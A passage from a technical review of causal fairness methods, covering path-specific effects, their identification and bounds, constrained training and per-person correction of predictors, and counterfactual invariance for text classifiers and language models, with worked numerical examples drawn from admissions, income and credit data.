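| No indirect discrimination | Nothing, or A | Paths through features with no legal justification |
| No direct discrimination within groups | The other direct causes of the decision | The direct path |
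| No direct discrimination against an individual | A and all features | The direct path |
| Counterfactual fairness | A and all features | All |
| Equal counterfactual error rates | A and the true label | The direct path or chosen indirect paths |

In this scheme, conditioning on all of a person's features and barring only certain indirect paths defines indirect discrimination against an individual, which Wu and colleagues say nobody had yet studied. The definition does not cover spurious effects, because both sides of the equation describe the same people. It also does not cover proxy discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it, because their definition is based on changing a proxy instead of A.

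### When data cannot determine a path effect

An effect is identified if every causal model that fits the graph and the data gives the same value for it. Path effects are often not identified, even without hidden variables. In the admissions graph, for example, the barred and allowed paths both go through educational opportunity. To compute the counterfactual, we need to know the same applicant's opportunities under both values of race, but data can show them under only one.

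Suppose 40 percent of applicants in group 0 and 60 percent in group 1 have good opportunities. Applicants with good opportunities get both coaching and strong preparation, and the others get neither. Either one is enough to pass the test, so 40 percent of group 0 pass. If A changed only along the coaching path, each applicant would have the coaching they would have received in group 1 and the preparation they would have received in group 0. If everyone who would have good opportunities in group 0 would also have them in group 1, 60 percent would pass. If the 40 percent and the 60 percent are different people, everyone would pass. The data fit both cases, so the effect along the barred coaching path could be anything from 20 to 60 percentage points.

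Wu and colleagues generalise this reasoning. A noise term can take countless values, but when variables have a fixed number of categories, it only selects one of finitely many response types. In this example there are four, according to whether a person would have good opportunities in both groups, in neither, only in group 0 or only in group 1. The observed data limit how common each type can be, and an optimisation program finds the smallest and largest path effects within those limits. These bounds are as tight as the graph and data allow, and if they coincide, the effect is identified. But the number of types grows quickly with the number of causes, from 16 for a yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes to more than 4 billion for one with five.

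Hidden common causes are a separate problem, and they may affect the Berkeley case. The statistician William Kruskal objected in the 1970s that a factor such as an applicant's state of residence might affect both department choice and admission. Bhadane and colleagues give skill in the department's subject as another possible factor. Department is then a collider, so comparing men and women within departments can mislead. If women applied to a selective department only when they were unusually well qualified, equal admission rates there could hide discrimination against them.

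Chiappa and Gillam describe a graphical test by Shpitser that covers both problems. Variables linked by hidden common causes belong to the same group, and each unlinked variable forms its own group. The effect is not identified if a barred path and an allowed path both go directly from A into the same group. In the admissions graph, both paths enter the same group at opportunity. At Berkeley, a hidden common cause of department and admission would put them in one group, which the indirect path enters at department and the direct path at admission.

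Bhadane and colleagues work out what can be learned from the Berkeley data if such a common cause exists. They use bounds on the effect that gender would have if everyone had to apply to the same department. These bounds can be extremely wide. If a tenth of each sex applied to a department and it admitted half of each group, the effect could lie anywhere between −90 and +90 percentage points, because there are no data on how that department would have treated everyone else.

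Bhadane and colleagues also test whether any model without a direct effect could have produced the data. For each department, they calculate the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, calculate the same share for women, and keep the larger. They then do the same for applicants who were rejected. If the two numbers add up to more than 1 for any department, there must be a direct effect. In a million simulated draws based on the data for the six largest departments, the sum never exceeded 1. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from the data, since passing the test does not rule out a direct effect.

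The test was also very unlikely to detect a hidden common cause here. The total can exceed 1 only if the share of men and the share of women who applied to a department add up to more than 100 percent, and no department came close. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted all the men and none of the women. The well-known conclusion that Berkeley's departments did not discriminate therefore depends on assuming no hidden common cause.

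When an effect is not identified, Nabi and Shpitser suggest trying to measure the hidden variable or a good substitute for it. They also suggest limiting the effect along a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identified. This works only if the effects along all those paths have the same sign, since otherwise a harmful effect and a helpful one could cancel. A third option is to use bounds, which *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) develops for harm along particular paths. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be computed, which they call "redefining success". Their objection seems right, because deleting an arrow does not change the influence it represents.

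### Who decides which paths are acceptable

None of these methods can determine which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser call this a domain-specific issue and give the example of a construction agency hiring workers. Gender affects how many children applicants have and how they perform on a strength test. They would bar the agency from considering gender directly or through the number of children, but allow the strength test because the job requires strength. The same test would be hard to defend for accountants. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes such choices as "deliberate judgment calls" by modellers and stakeholders.

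The law provides some guidance. Nabi and Shpitser cite a 1996 US appeals court opinion whose central question was whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". That is close to the definition of a direct effect. *Mind the Gap* (2024) similarly links direct effects to the US doctrine of disparate treatment. The broader doctrine of disparate impact can also cover indirect and spurious effects, but an employer may defend a practice as a business necessity. The paper distinguishes weak from strong business necessity, so a path can have more than two possible legal statuses.

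This defence also bears on the conflict between group statistics. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) place demographic parity and predictive parity, a criterion related to calibration, on a spectrum defined by business necessity. Choosing between the two then partly means deciding which influences a business may justify.

Researchers are still extending path-specific methods, but people must still decide which paths to allow. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) applies these methods to treatment decisions that rely on pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. These devices can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, and few people would defend letting race influence treatment through a measurement error. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*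 (2026) uses path-specific effects and treats the direct effect as a path with a single arrow. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a measure of path-specific harm with a sensitivity analysis, and notes that path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which paths are admissible.

Giving institutions that choice is risky because they have an interest in excusing their own practices. They may also benefit from choosing which people to compare. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a technology company's direct discrimination lowers women's chances of being hired by about 9 percentage points on average. The company replies that it mainly wants very highly educated applicants and treats men and women in that group equally. This is accurate, but the group makes up only about one applicant in fifteen.

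## How is a predictor trained to ignore only the barred routes?

Leaving out the protected attribute removes only its direct influence. A developer could also leave out every variable on a barred path, but that would discard the part of each variable that has nothing to do with the attribute. In 2018, Nabi and Shpitser proposed limiting the estimated unfair effect while fitting the model, and Chiappa and Gillam proposed correcting each person's variables before making a prediction.

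### Constraining the effect during training

Nabi and Shpitser fit a statistical model of the variables by maximum likelihood. Among the parameter values that keep the unfair effect within the limit, they choose those that make the observed data most probable. The fitted model describes a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the real one but has little or no unfair effect.

New applicants, however, come from the real world, where the unfair influence has already affected their mediators. Nobody knows what values those mediators would have had in the fair world, so Nabi and Shpitser average over the possible values and predict from the applicant's remaining variables.

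They tried this on the Adult dataset, records on 48,842 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000. They barred the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if sex affected her along those paths as it affects a man. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 percent, because the constrained predictions used only sex, age and nationality and averaged over education, occupation and working hours. Leaving sex out of an ordinary model kept accuracy at 82 percent but did not remove the unfair effect.

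Accuracy fell less on the COMPAS data, where the constraint barred only the direct path from race to reoffending. It dropped from 67.8 to 66.4 percent with the constraint, and to 64.0 percent when race was left out instead.

The constraint applies to an estimate of the effect, which can be wrong. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser fitted an incorrect model of the outcome and held the estimated effect between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitted model met the constraint, but a more robust estimator still gave an effect of 3.07. They recommend estimators that stay valid when the outcome model is wrong, although these still need correct models of the attribute and the mediator.

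*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) makes the method easier to use by rewriting the likelihood so that the unfair effect is a parameter, which standard software can set to zero. It also avoids the averaging by fitting old records and new applicants together, treating the new applicants' outcomes as missing data. The drawback is that the model needs retraining whenever new applicants arrive.

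### Correcting each person's variables

Chiappa and Gillam wanted to keep the individual information that averaging discards. They explain their method with a linear model:

- M = θ^m + θ_a^m A + θ_c^m C + ε_m
- L = θ^l + θ_a^l A + θ_c^l C + θ_m^l M + ε_l
- Y = θ^y + θ_a^y A + θ_c^y C + θ_m^y M + θ_l^y L + ε_y

Here θ_a^m is the direct effect of A on M, and the other coefficients are named the same way. A is 0 (the baseline) or 1, and the ε terms are independent noise. The construction agency from the previous section fits this model if A is 1 for women, C is age, M is the number of children, L is the score on a strength test and Y is a supervisor's rating. As before, the agency allows only the path A → L → Y.

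Multiplying the coefficients along each barred path gives:

- A → Y: θ_a^y
- A → M → Y: θ_a^m θ_m^y
- A → M → L → Y: θ_a^m θ_m^l θ_l^y

Their sum is the unfair effect, θ_a^y + θ_a^m(θ_m^y + θ_l^y θ_m^l).

To put in numbers, measure age from its average, so that C = 0 for an applicant of average age, and suppose that for such applicants

- M = 1 + A + ε_m
- L = 20 − 3A − M + ε_l
- Y = 50 − 4A − 2M + L + ε_y

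The unfair effect is −4 + 1 × (−2 + 1 × (−1)) = −7. A woman with three children who scores 22 on the test has a predicted rating of 50 − 4 − 6 + 22 = 62. Subtracting the unfair effect of −7 gives a fair prediction of 69.

Recomputing her variables gives the same answer. Her noise terms are ε_m = 1 and ε_l = 8. We keep these, set A to 0 on the links A → M and A → Y, and leave A at 1 on the allowed link A → L:

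| | Actual | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Children, M | 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Test score, L | 22 | 20 − 3 − 2 + 8 = 23 |
| Predicted rating, Y | 62 | 50 − 0 − 4 + 23 = 69 |

The two calculations agree for any coefficients. The correction subtracts θ_a^m from M and θ_m^l θ_a^m from L, and it drops θ_a^y from the last equation. Together they lower the prediction by exactly the unfair effect. The test score L needs correcting even though A → L is allowed, because part of A's effect on it passes through M.

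Suppose instead that a constrained fit sets θ_a^m and θ_a^y to zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Averaging over M and L then gives every woman of average age a rating of 64, whatever her test score. The correction gives this applicant 69 because it keeps her noise terms, including her unusually good test result.

Loftus and colleagues object that it is unclear in what sense either method's predictions are the best possible. They suggest giving an ordinary learning algorithm only inputs that the barred paths cannot change. Suppose a university allows gender's influence through department choice but bars its direct influence on an applicant's funding. The inputs could then be the department and the funding the applicant would have received there under each gender. Both funding values are included whatever the applicant's gender, so the direct influence cannot change the inputs,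 and the algorithm can use them in whatever way predicts most accurately. This approach requires structural equations good enough to estimate the funding the applicant would have received under the other gender.

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) largely answers the objection for constrained training. For two standard measures of error, it derives formulas for the most accurate predictor with an average unfair effect of zero. The formulas adjust the best unconstrained prediction by an amount that depends on the size of the unfair effect and on how much each person's prediction contributes to it. The predictor can use a person's own mediators, because the constraint changes only the prediction function. But the average can still be zero when there are opposite unfair effects on different people. Chiappa and Gillam's individual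 correction is meant to rule out such effects.

### How the attribute leaks into the noise

For data that a linear model fits poorly, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks and replace the noise terms with latent variables, H_m and H_l, which stand for whatever is individual about a person's M and L. A prediction takes four steps:

1. A network estimates the distribution of H_m and H_l from the person's data, and the program draws several hundred values from it.
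2. For each draw, the model regenerates M with A at its baseline.
3. It regenerates L from the corrected M and the person's actual A.
4. It predicts Y from the corrected variables with A at its baseline, and averages the predictions over all the draws.

The correction keeps everything in the noise, so it works only if the noise is independent of A. This can fail if the model is wrong. Suppose being a woman adds two children for older applicants and none for younger ones, but the fitted model adds one at every age. The correction then removes only one of the two children from an older woman's record, and with the coefficients above, the remaining one lowers her rating by 3 points. A younger woman's rating rises by 3 points, because the correction removes a child that had nothing to do with her gender.

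Chiappa and Gillam demonstrated such a leak by generating data with a nonlinear term that their fitted model lacked. The latent variable absorbed the term, so its distribution differed between the groups, although the model assumed it was the same. To correct this, they add a training penalty that grows with the distance between the latent variables' distributions in the two groups. They measure this distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Veitch and his co-authors also use.

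This catches only some leaks. If women and men are equally common and half of each group is older, the leftover noise in the example above has the same distribution in both groups. The MMD would then be zero, even though individual predictions are wrong by 3 points. A model flexible enough to learn that the effect depends on age would avoid the problem.

### Tests on admissions, income and credit

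Chiappa and Gillam first altered the Berkeley admissions data to favour men directly. Predictions from department and gender were 71.6 percent accurate, while predictions from department alone, the target, were 67.9 percent accurate. Their method reached 67.1 percent on 1,026 held-out applicants, so it lost little of the permitted information. However, accuracy is only indirect evidence that the method removed the direct effect of gender.

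On the Adult data they barred the same paths as Nabi and Shpitser. They trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then switched it on:

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | MMD for marital status (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

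The first 3,000 steps with the penalty removed most of the difference between the groups and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. The last 5,000 steps lowered accuracy by more than 5 points and did not reduce the MMD for marital status. Chiappa and Gillam describe the final accuracy as that of a dummy classifier, which learns nothing from the features. By that standard, the 72 percent accuracy from constrained training was no better than a dummy classifier's.

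Chiappa and Gillam's accuracy of about 80 percent is only loosely comparable with Nabi and Shpitser's 72 percent. Nabi and Shpitser used simpler models and reported their model's estimate of the remaining unfair effect. Chiappa and Gillam reported the MMD instead, so we can't tell whether the two methods removed the same amount of unfairness.

The German Credit dataset has 1,000 loan applicants. In this experiment, the barred routes were the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, housing and checking account status. Accuracy was 76 percent with or without the correction, and the latent variables differed little between the sexes even before the penalty was applied. This suggests that the correction barely reduced accuracy, but the test set had only 300 people, so a difference of one percentage point is three people.

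### Removing one influence without distorting another

After training removes a barred influence, a predictor can still recover much of it through other variables. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* shows this with a simulated outcome, Y = −X + Z + W plus noise, where the direct effect of X is barred and both Z and W are correlated with X. Penalising the influence of X brought its coefficient from −1 to 0, but the coefficients of Z and W fell from about 1 to about 0.5 because they now acted as proxies for X. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint does not prevent this, since they note that in a linear regression with only the direct path barred, setting the effect to zero is the same as dropping the attribute. Chiappa and Gillam's linear correction avoids the problem because it keeps the original coefficients.

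Fair tuning, the 2026 paper's remedy, retrains an ordinary neural network with two penalties. One penalises changes in the prediction when the barred input changes, and the other penalises departures from the allowed inputs' original influence. Training can fully achieve both goals only if the barred and allowed inputs do not interact. If Y = X × Z × W, for example, the influence of the allowed input W depends on the barred input X, so no predictor can reproduce that influence while ignoring X.

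The tuned networks were about equally accurate on the COMPAS data, with the direct effects of race, sex and age barred. The network with the stronger penalty on departures best preserved the influence of prior offences and charge severity, but it also kept slightly more of the barred effects.

### If the causal graph is wrong

All these experiments assume that the causal graph is correct, so they cannot show that a predictor is fair to real people. The assumptions about hidden variables differed between the two 2018 papers, even for the Adult data. Nabi and Shpitser included a hidden common cause of marital status and income, whereas Chiappa and Gillam gave each corrected variable its own hidden variable.

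Both papers also assume independent noise, which Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, consider implausible for most fairness data. If nothing in the model affects sex, independent noise implies that the women in a dataset, had they been men, would on average look like the men in it. A randomised trial guarantees this similarity, unlike a pool of job applicants. If discouragement keeps all but the strongest women from applying, the noise differs between the groups, and an MMD penalty would erase a real difference in ability.

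One response to doubts about the graph is to find the smallest amount of hidden confounding that would make a predictor unacceptably unfair, as described in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). Experts then judge whether that much confounding is plausible. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) calculate upper and lower bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects for a given strength of confounding, then train a neural network to limit the worst-case effects. The guarantee holds only if the real confounding is no stronger than assumed.

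*CausalPre* (2025) modifies the training data to try to make every causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome pass through a variable someone has declared admissible. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) generates counterfactual records and trains a predictor on the enlarged dataset, but still needs a causal graph. *FairPFN* (2025) applies a foundation model for tabular data to causal fairness and measures unfairness by the gap between actual and counterfactual predictions.

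*Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) uses a language model to help learn the causal graph from data. The evaluation counts the direct and indirect paths from sensitive variables to outcomes and compares them with those in a known graph. This is a sensible test because one missing arrow can hide a barred path, but it is possible only where researchers already know the true graph.

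## What is counterfactual invariance, and which part of an input may an invariant model use?

The methods described so far rely on a causal graph, and often on equations, for a handful of named variables. Nobody can draw up such a model for everything that goes into a written review. Developers of text classifiers therefore often use stress tests, in which they change a detail that should not matter and see whether the prediction changes. For example, a sentiment classifier should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) turned this practice into a causal definition and worked out which part of an input a model can use if it must pass every such test.

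### Passing every stress test

A model f predicts a label Y from an input X, and Z is a variable that should not influence the prediction. The potential outcome X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z been z, with everything that Z does not affect held fixed. Under Definition 1.1 of the paper, f is counterfactually invariant to Z when every pair of values z and z′ satisfies

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere.

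"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. A stress test compares one pair of inputs, such as a review and its edited copy, but the definition covers every pair, including pairs nobody could produce. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" is much easier than writing the long review that a delighted customer would have written if the shoes had disappointed them.

### Three parts of an input

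Veitch and colleagues sort whatever X contains by its causal relation to Y and Z, without trying to list the topics, tones and other qualities of a text. They do this for two causal structures.

In causal prediction, the input affects the label. An example is using a product review's text (X) to predict how many "helpful" votes (Y) it will get, where Z is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading the text, so X affects Y. In anti-causal prediction, the label affects the input. An example is using a review (X) to predict a film's star rating (Y), where Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes what they write, so Y affects X.

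| Part of X | Predicting votes from text (causal) | Predicting a rating from text (anti-causal) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected part, X_Z^⊥ | Sentiment does not affect it, but it may affect votes, like the review's topic | Genre does not affect it, but the rating may, like the word "superb" |
| Part with no causal link to Y, X_Y^⊥ | Sentiment may affect it, but it does not affect votes, like a smiley | Genre may affect it, but the rating does not, like a mention of a wedding |
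| Part tied to both, X_{Y∧Z} | Sentiment affects it and it affects votes, like length and detail | Genre and rating both affect it, like the word "hilarious" |

The part of the input tied to both Y and Z can create an association between them. For example, enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. In the anti-causal case, this part is a collider, so conditioning on it links genre and rating. If the actor Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, then among reviews that mention him, reviews of comedies are more likely to have high ratings.

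Y and Z can also be associated through confounding or selection. Books may get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers may be readier to mark reviews as helpful. Or a dataset may include only films with at least 100 reviews, so that it contains most romantic comedies but only the excellent horror films. A model trained on such data can learn to use smileys or mentions of weddings as stand-ins for Z, even though they have no causal link to Y, and it will then fail stress tests.

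It is not always clear which structure applies. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that a writer may have the label in mind, so that the label affects the text, but an annotator has to read the text to choose a label. The direction matters because invariance implies different group statistics in the two structures, as Veitch and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2.

### Purely spurious associations

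Correlations alone cannot show which words a model should ignore. Eisenstein demonstrates this with a toy grammar for sentences about food. Suppose 80 percent of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80 percent of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. Conversely, if "was" and "was not" appear equally often with "delicious" and "disappointing", none of these words predicts sentiment on its own, but swapping "was" for "was not", or "delicious" for "disappointing", reverses it.

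Veitch and colleagues therefore define a spurious association in causal terms. The association between Y and Z is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X, given X_Z^⊥ and Z.

Anyone who knew Z and the unaffected part would then learn nothing more about Y from the rest of the input. A smiley meets this condition if it predicts votes only because it reveals the sentiment. Review length does not meet it if sentiment affects length and length affects votes.

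Z can still predict Y when the association is purely spurious. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts recorded crimes. In this example, race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted but not whether a person commits one. Race therefore helps to predict the record, although it does not help to predict the person's conduct.

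If the association is not purely spurious, an invariant model may have to ignore useful information. In an extreme example from Veitch and colleagues, X is 1 when Y and Z are both 1, and otherwise 0. Setting Z to 0 always makes X equal 0, while setting Z to 1 makes X equal Y. No part of X is unaffected by Z, so an invariant model must give the same output for X = 0 and X = 1, even though X = 1 guarantees that Y = 1.

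### Finding the unaffected part

Lemma 3.1 of the paper is meant to show that "the part that Z does not affect" is well defined. According to the lemma, if Z is discrete (as genres are), there is a variable X_Z^⊥, computed from X, such that a model is invariant exactly when its prediction depends on X_Z^⊥ alone.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example where X = U + 2Z, and U and Z are independent coin tosses that come up 0 or 1. X can therefore be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Changing Z moves X by 2, so the part of X that stays the same is whether it is odd. A model that uses only this part is invariant, but a model that treats 1 and 3 differently is not.

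The proof is easier to follow if we think of a variable as the set of yes-or-no questions that its value answers. It has three steps:

1. The list of potential outcomes, X(0), X(1) and so on, is the same whatever value Z takes. If this list alone determines f(X), changing Z should not change the prediction, so f is invariant.
2. Conversely, Z picks which item on the list becomes the actual X. If f is invariant, it gives the same result for every item, so the list alone determines f(X).
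3. Invariant predictions are therefore those that can be worked out from X and also from the list. X_Z^⊥ answers exactly the questions that both X and the list can answer.

In the example, the list is U and U + 2, which determines U but not Z. Whether X is odd or even also determines U, so U is the information that X and the list share.

### A case where the construction fails

The first step of the proof has a gap. Suppose X(z) is still U + 2z, but U is now drawn from a normal distribution and Z is 1 exactly when U is positive.

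| U | Z | X(0) | X(1) | Actual X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

U can now be computed from the list of potential outcomes, and Z from U, so the list determines X. By the first step, a model that returns X would then be invariant and the whole input would count as unaffected, even though X(0) and X(1) always differ by 2.

The lemma also fails here for every other choice of X_Z^⊥. The actual X never falls between 0 and 2, so a model that returns 1 in that gap and 0 elsewhere always returns 0 on real data. A constant can be computed from any variable, so the lemma implies that this model is invariant. But when U = 1, the model returns 1 for X(0) and 0 for X(1), so it is not invariant.

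The missing assumption is that every value of Z has a positive probability among cases with the same list of potential outcomes. Suppose this holds and the list determines f(X). Some cases with a given list have Z = 0, so f(X(0)) must equal the value that the list determines. Others have Z = 1, so f(X(1)) must equal the same value, and the model is therefore invariant.

Real datasets can violate this assumption. If a collection contained only well-rated comedies and badly rated romances, one could infer a person's rating, and therefore the genre, from the reviews that person might have written. Veitch and colleagues say that their approach needs the unaffected part to be independent of Z in the data, and they call this a limitation. This requirement would exclude the example with U and Z, but the lemma itself requires only that Z be discrete.

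### Three versions of invariance

Definition 1.1 compares predictions case by case. Other researchers compare distributions, which can give a different answer. Fawkes and Evans separate three versions:

- **Almost-sure invariance:** a variable Y satisfies Y(z) = Y(z′) with probability 1, for all z and z′.
- **Distributional invariance:** among cases that share some facts W and whose actual Z is z, the potential outcomes Y(z) and Y(z′) have the same distribution.
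- **Functional invariance:** the prediction f(X) is almost-surely invariant, which is Definition 1.1.

Fawkes and Evans adapted the distributional version from *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (2022) by Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, who considered counterfactuals about single individuals too fine-grained for their purposes. Fawkes and Evans always condition on the actual value of Z, so their comparison is about what would have happened to cases whose Z was in fact z. Quinzan and colleagues did not always do this.

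An example with two coin tosses shows that a variable can be distributionally invariant without being almost surely invariant. Let Z and U be independent fair tosses, and let Y = Z + U modulo 2, which is 0 if the tosses agree and 1 if they differ. Then Y(0) = U and Y(1) = 1 − U. Each is 1 with probability one half, whatever the value of Z, so Y is distributionally invariant. But Y(0) and Y(1) always differ, so Y is not almost surely invariant. The hidden-trait rule that Loftus and colleagues imagined has the same structure.

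Adding Y to W reveals the effect of changing Z, but adding unrelated facts does not. If Z = 0 and Y = 1, then U must be 1, so changing Z would certainly make Y equal 0. Fawkes and Evans prove that almost-sure invariance always implies distributional invariance, and that the reverse is guaranteed only if W contains the outcome.

This explains why they consider Definition 1.1 equivalent to the original definition of counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues' definition compares distributions, but it conditions on all of a person's features, x. If the prediction is a fixed function of x, the actual prediction is then f(x) with probability 1. The counterfactual prediction can have the same distribution only if it is also f(x) with probability 1. Anthis and Veitch write counterfactual fairness as f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)).

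The equivalence does not extend to randomized predictors, a difference Silva dismissed as useless in practice. It also depends on giving both models the same inputs. In the red-car example, where X = A + U, the fair predictor X − A needs A as an input. If U takes whole-number values and the model's only input is X, invariance requires f(u) = f(u + 1) for every u, so the model must give everyone the same prediction. Comparing the definitions on equal terms therefore requires including A in the input.

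### Why the unaffected part may be empty

Kusner and colleagues showed that any function of variables that Z does not affect is invariant. Fawkes and Evans proved that in almost all causal models with only discrete variables, every invariant function uses only non-descendants of Z. In these models, if Z affects every input, the only invariant functions are constants, and X_Z^⊥ is empty.

For example, let X be whether a review contains an exclamation mark and Z whether its author is pleased. Each reviewer uses exclamation marks always, never, only when pleased or only when displeased. If even one reviewer in a thousand uses them only when pleased, an invariant model must give the same output for reviews with and without them.

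Letting the model see Z as well does not help here. Its prediction is then f(x, z), where x = 1 means an exclamation mark and z = 1 means a pleased author. The "never" type requires f(0, 0) = f(0, 1), the "always" type requires f(1, 0) = f(1, 1), and the "only when pleased" type requires f(0, 0) = f(1, 1). If all three types exist, the four predictions must be equal.

A useful exception needs some types to have a probability of exactly zero. "Almost all" means that if someone drew the probabilities of the types at random from a continuous distribution, they would have zero chance of getting an exception. For any given function, invariance is a polynomial equation in these probabilities, which holds either everywhere or almost nowhere. For every function that uses a descendant of Z, Fawkes and Evans construct a model in which the equation fails, so it holds almost nowhere. Inputs with finitely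 many values allow only finitely many yes-or-no functions, so the exceptions for all of them together still have probability zero.

The paper's own example, X = U + 2Z, is an exception, because X is a descendant of Z and yet an invariant model can use whether X is odd. If Z moved X by 1 instead of 2 in one case per thousand, a model that used this would no longer be exactly invariant. The result rules out only exact invariance, though. The model would still give the same prediction in 999 cases out of 1,000 when Z changed, which may be good enough in practice.

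Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, because they show how a fair predictor can use descendants of the protected attribute. Their method combines a person's actual and counterfactual features without regard to order, for example by averaging them, as in Silva's example of the two applicants' test scores.

This does not contradict Fawkes and Evans. Averaging gives exact invariance if, for instance, a disability lowers everyone's score by exactly 10 points, but Fawkes and Evans's exceptions need that kind of special structure. When a person's data do not determine U, Zuo and colleagues draw a value that fits the data, and their guarantee assumes the same draw in both worlds. A deployed model that received the counterfactual record would have to draw again, from different possibilities. For example, someone who uses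 an exclamation mark in a negative review may use them always or only when displeased, while someone who uses one in a positive review may use them always or only when pleased.

### Continuous data

Fawkes and Evans leave open whether continuous models that allow useful invariant functions are also special exceptions. The additive equation X = A + ε is one such model, but it assumes that a person's noise term would stay the same if their value of A were different. Silva contrasts it with X = A + ε_A, where each value of A has its own noise term.

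Suppose that A is 0 or 1 and that the two noise terms are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Changing A then typically changes X − A by about 0.45 standard deviations. Only a constant function is exactly invariant, because every combination of X(0) and X(1) is possible and exact invariance would require the same prediction for all of them. This remains true for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Continuous data are therefore not enough for a non-constant function to be exactly invariant, which also requires a precise link between X(0) and X(1).

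Research on images often assumes such a link. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) describes images as a mixture of content, which is shared across domains, and style, which is specific to a domain. In pictures of coloured digits, the content is which digit appears and the style is the colours. For male and female faces, the content includes facial expressions. Content plausibly stays the same when someone recolours a digit. This is less obvious for a face, since a person of another sex might not have worn exactly the same expression.

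### Text

Text is discrete, because there are only finitely many strings of a given length. If we treat a whole review as one variable that sentiment affects, the result of Fawkes and Evans applies, so an invariant predictor must be constant in almost all models. Here "almost all models" means models in which a change of sentiment could turn any review into any other. An edit that replaces one word is far more restricted, and a classifier can be invariant to it by ignoring that word. But such an edit may poorly imitate a real change in Z, which could also alter the review's length, topics and tone.

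Eisenstein doubts that anyone can specify a full causal model of language, but he thinks partial models can still support particular invariance requirements. For example, the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to who the actors are, even if some actors tend to appear in better films.

Even a narrow requirement like this assumes that X(z) is a single, definite text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that it usually is not. One can change a patient's gender in a medical question by swapping the pronouns or by stating the gender outright, and a model may respond differently to the two versions. Every edit therefore changes both the variable and the wording. In a test on 919 clinical cases, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and 14.1 percent of the time when they only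 paraphrased a sentence. The difference is not statistically significant. The model was not invariant to the edits, but this test gives little reason to attribute the changes in its answers to gender.

Open-ended answers need an even looser definition. An answer that says "she" about a female patient should not count as different from one that says "he" about a male patient. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore compare what they call task-relevant behaviour, which covers an answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. They require the distribution of this behaviour to be approximately the same for two prompts that differ only in the demographic details. This is a form of distributional invariance, so it could hold even if individual answers differed. They apply this requirement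 only when the demographic details are irrelevant to the request, since a good answer to some medical questions depends on the patient's sex.

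## How do the definitions differ on one worked case?

The differences are easiest to see in a small constructed example. A firm wants to predict how much each job applicant would sell in their first year (Y). Applicants come from two equally large groups, A = 0 and A = 1. The firm knows how many days of travel an applicant offers (D), how strong their ties to local business clubs are (T) and how skilled they are (S). The true equations are:

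- D = 2A + U_D
- T = 3A + U_T
- Y = D + T + S + e

U_D, U_T, S and e are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the units are arbitrary. On average, members of group 1 offer to travel more and have stronger ties, but the groups are equally skilled. The firm accepts A's influence through travel because applicants choose how much to offer. It does not accept A's influence through ties because the clubs excluded group 0 for decades.

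According to *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026), this is a policy decision that the firm should document and open to appeal. Such a policy can bar variables that predict the outcome, such as ties to clubs in this case.

### Three predictions for one applicant

With no fairness constraint, the best predictor is D + T + S. Its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the unpredictable term e. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 5. Unawareness does not help, because the formula already leaves A out.

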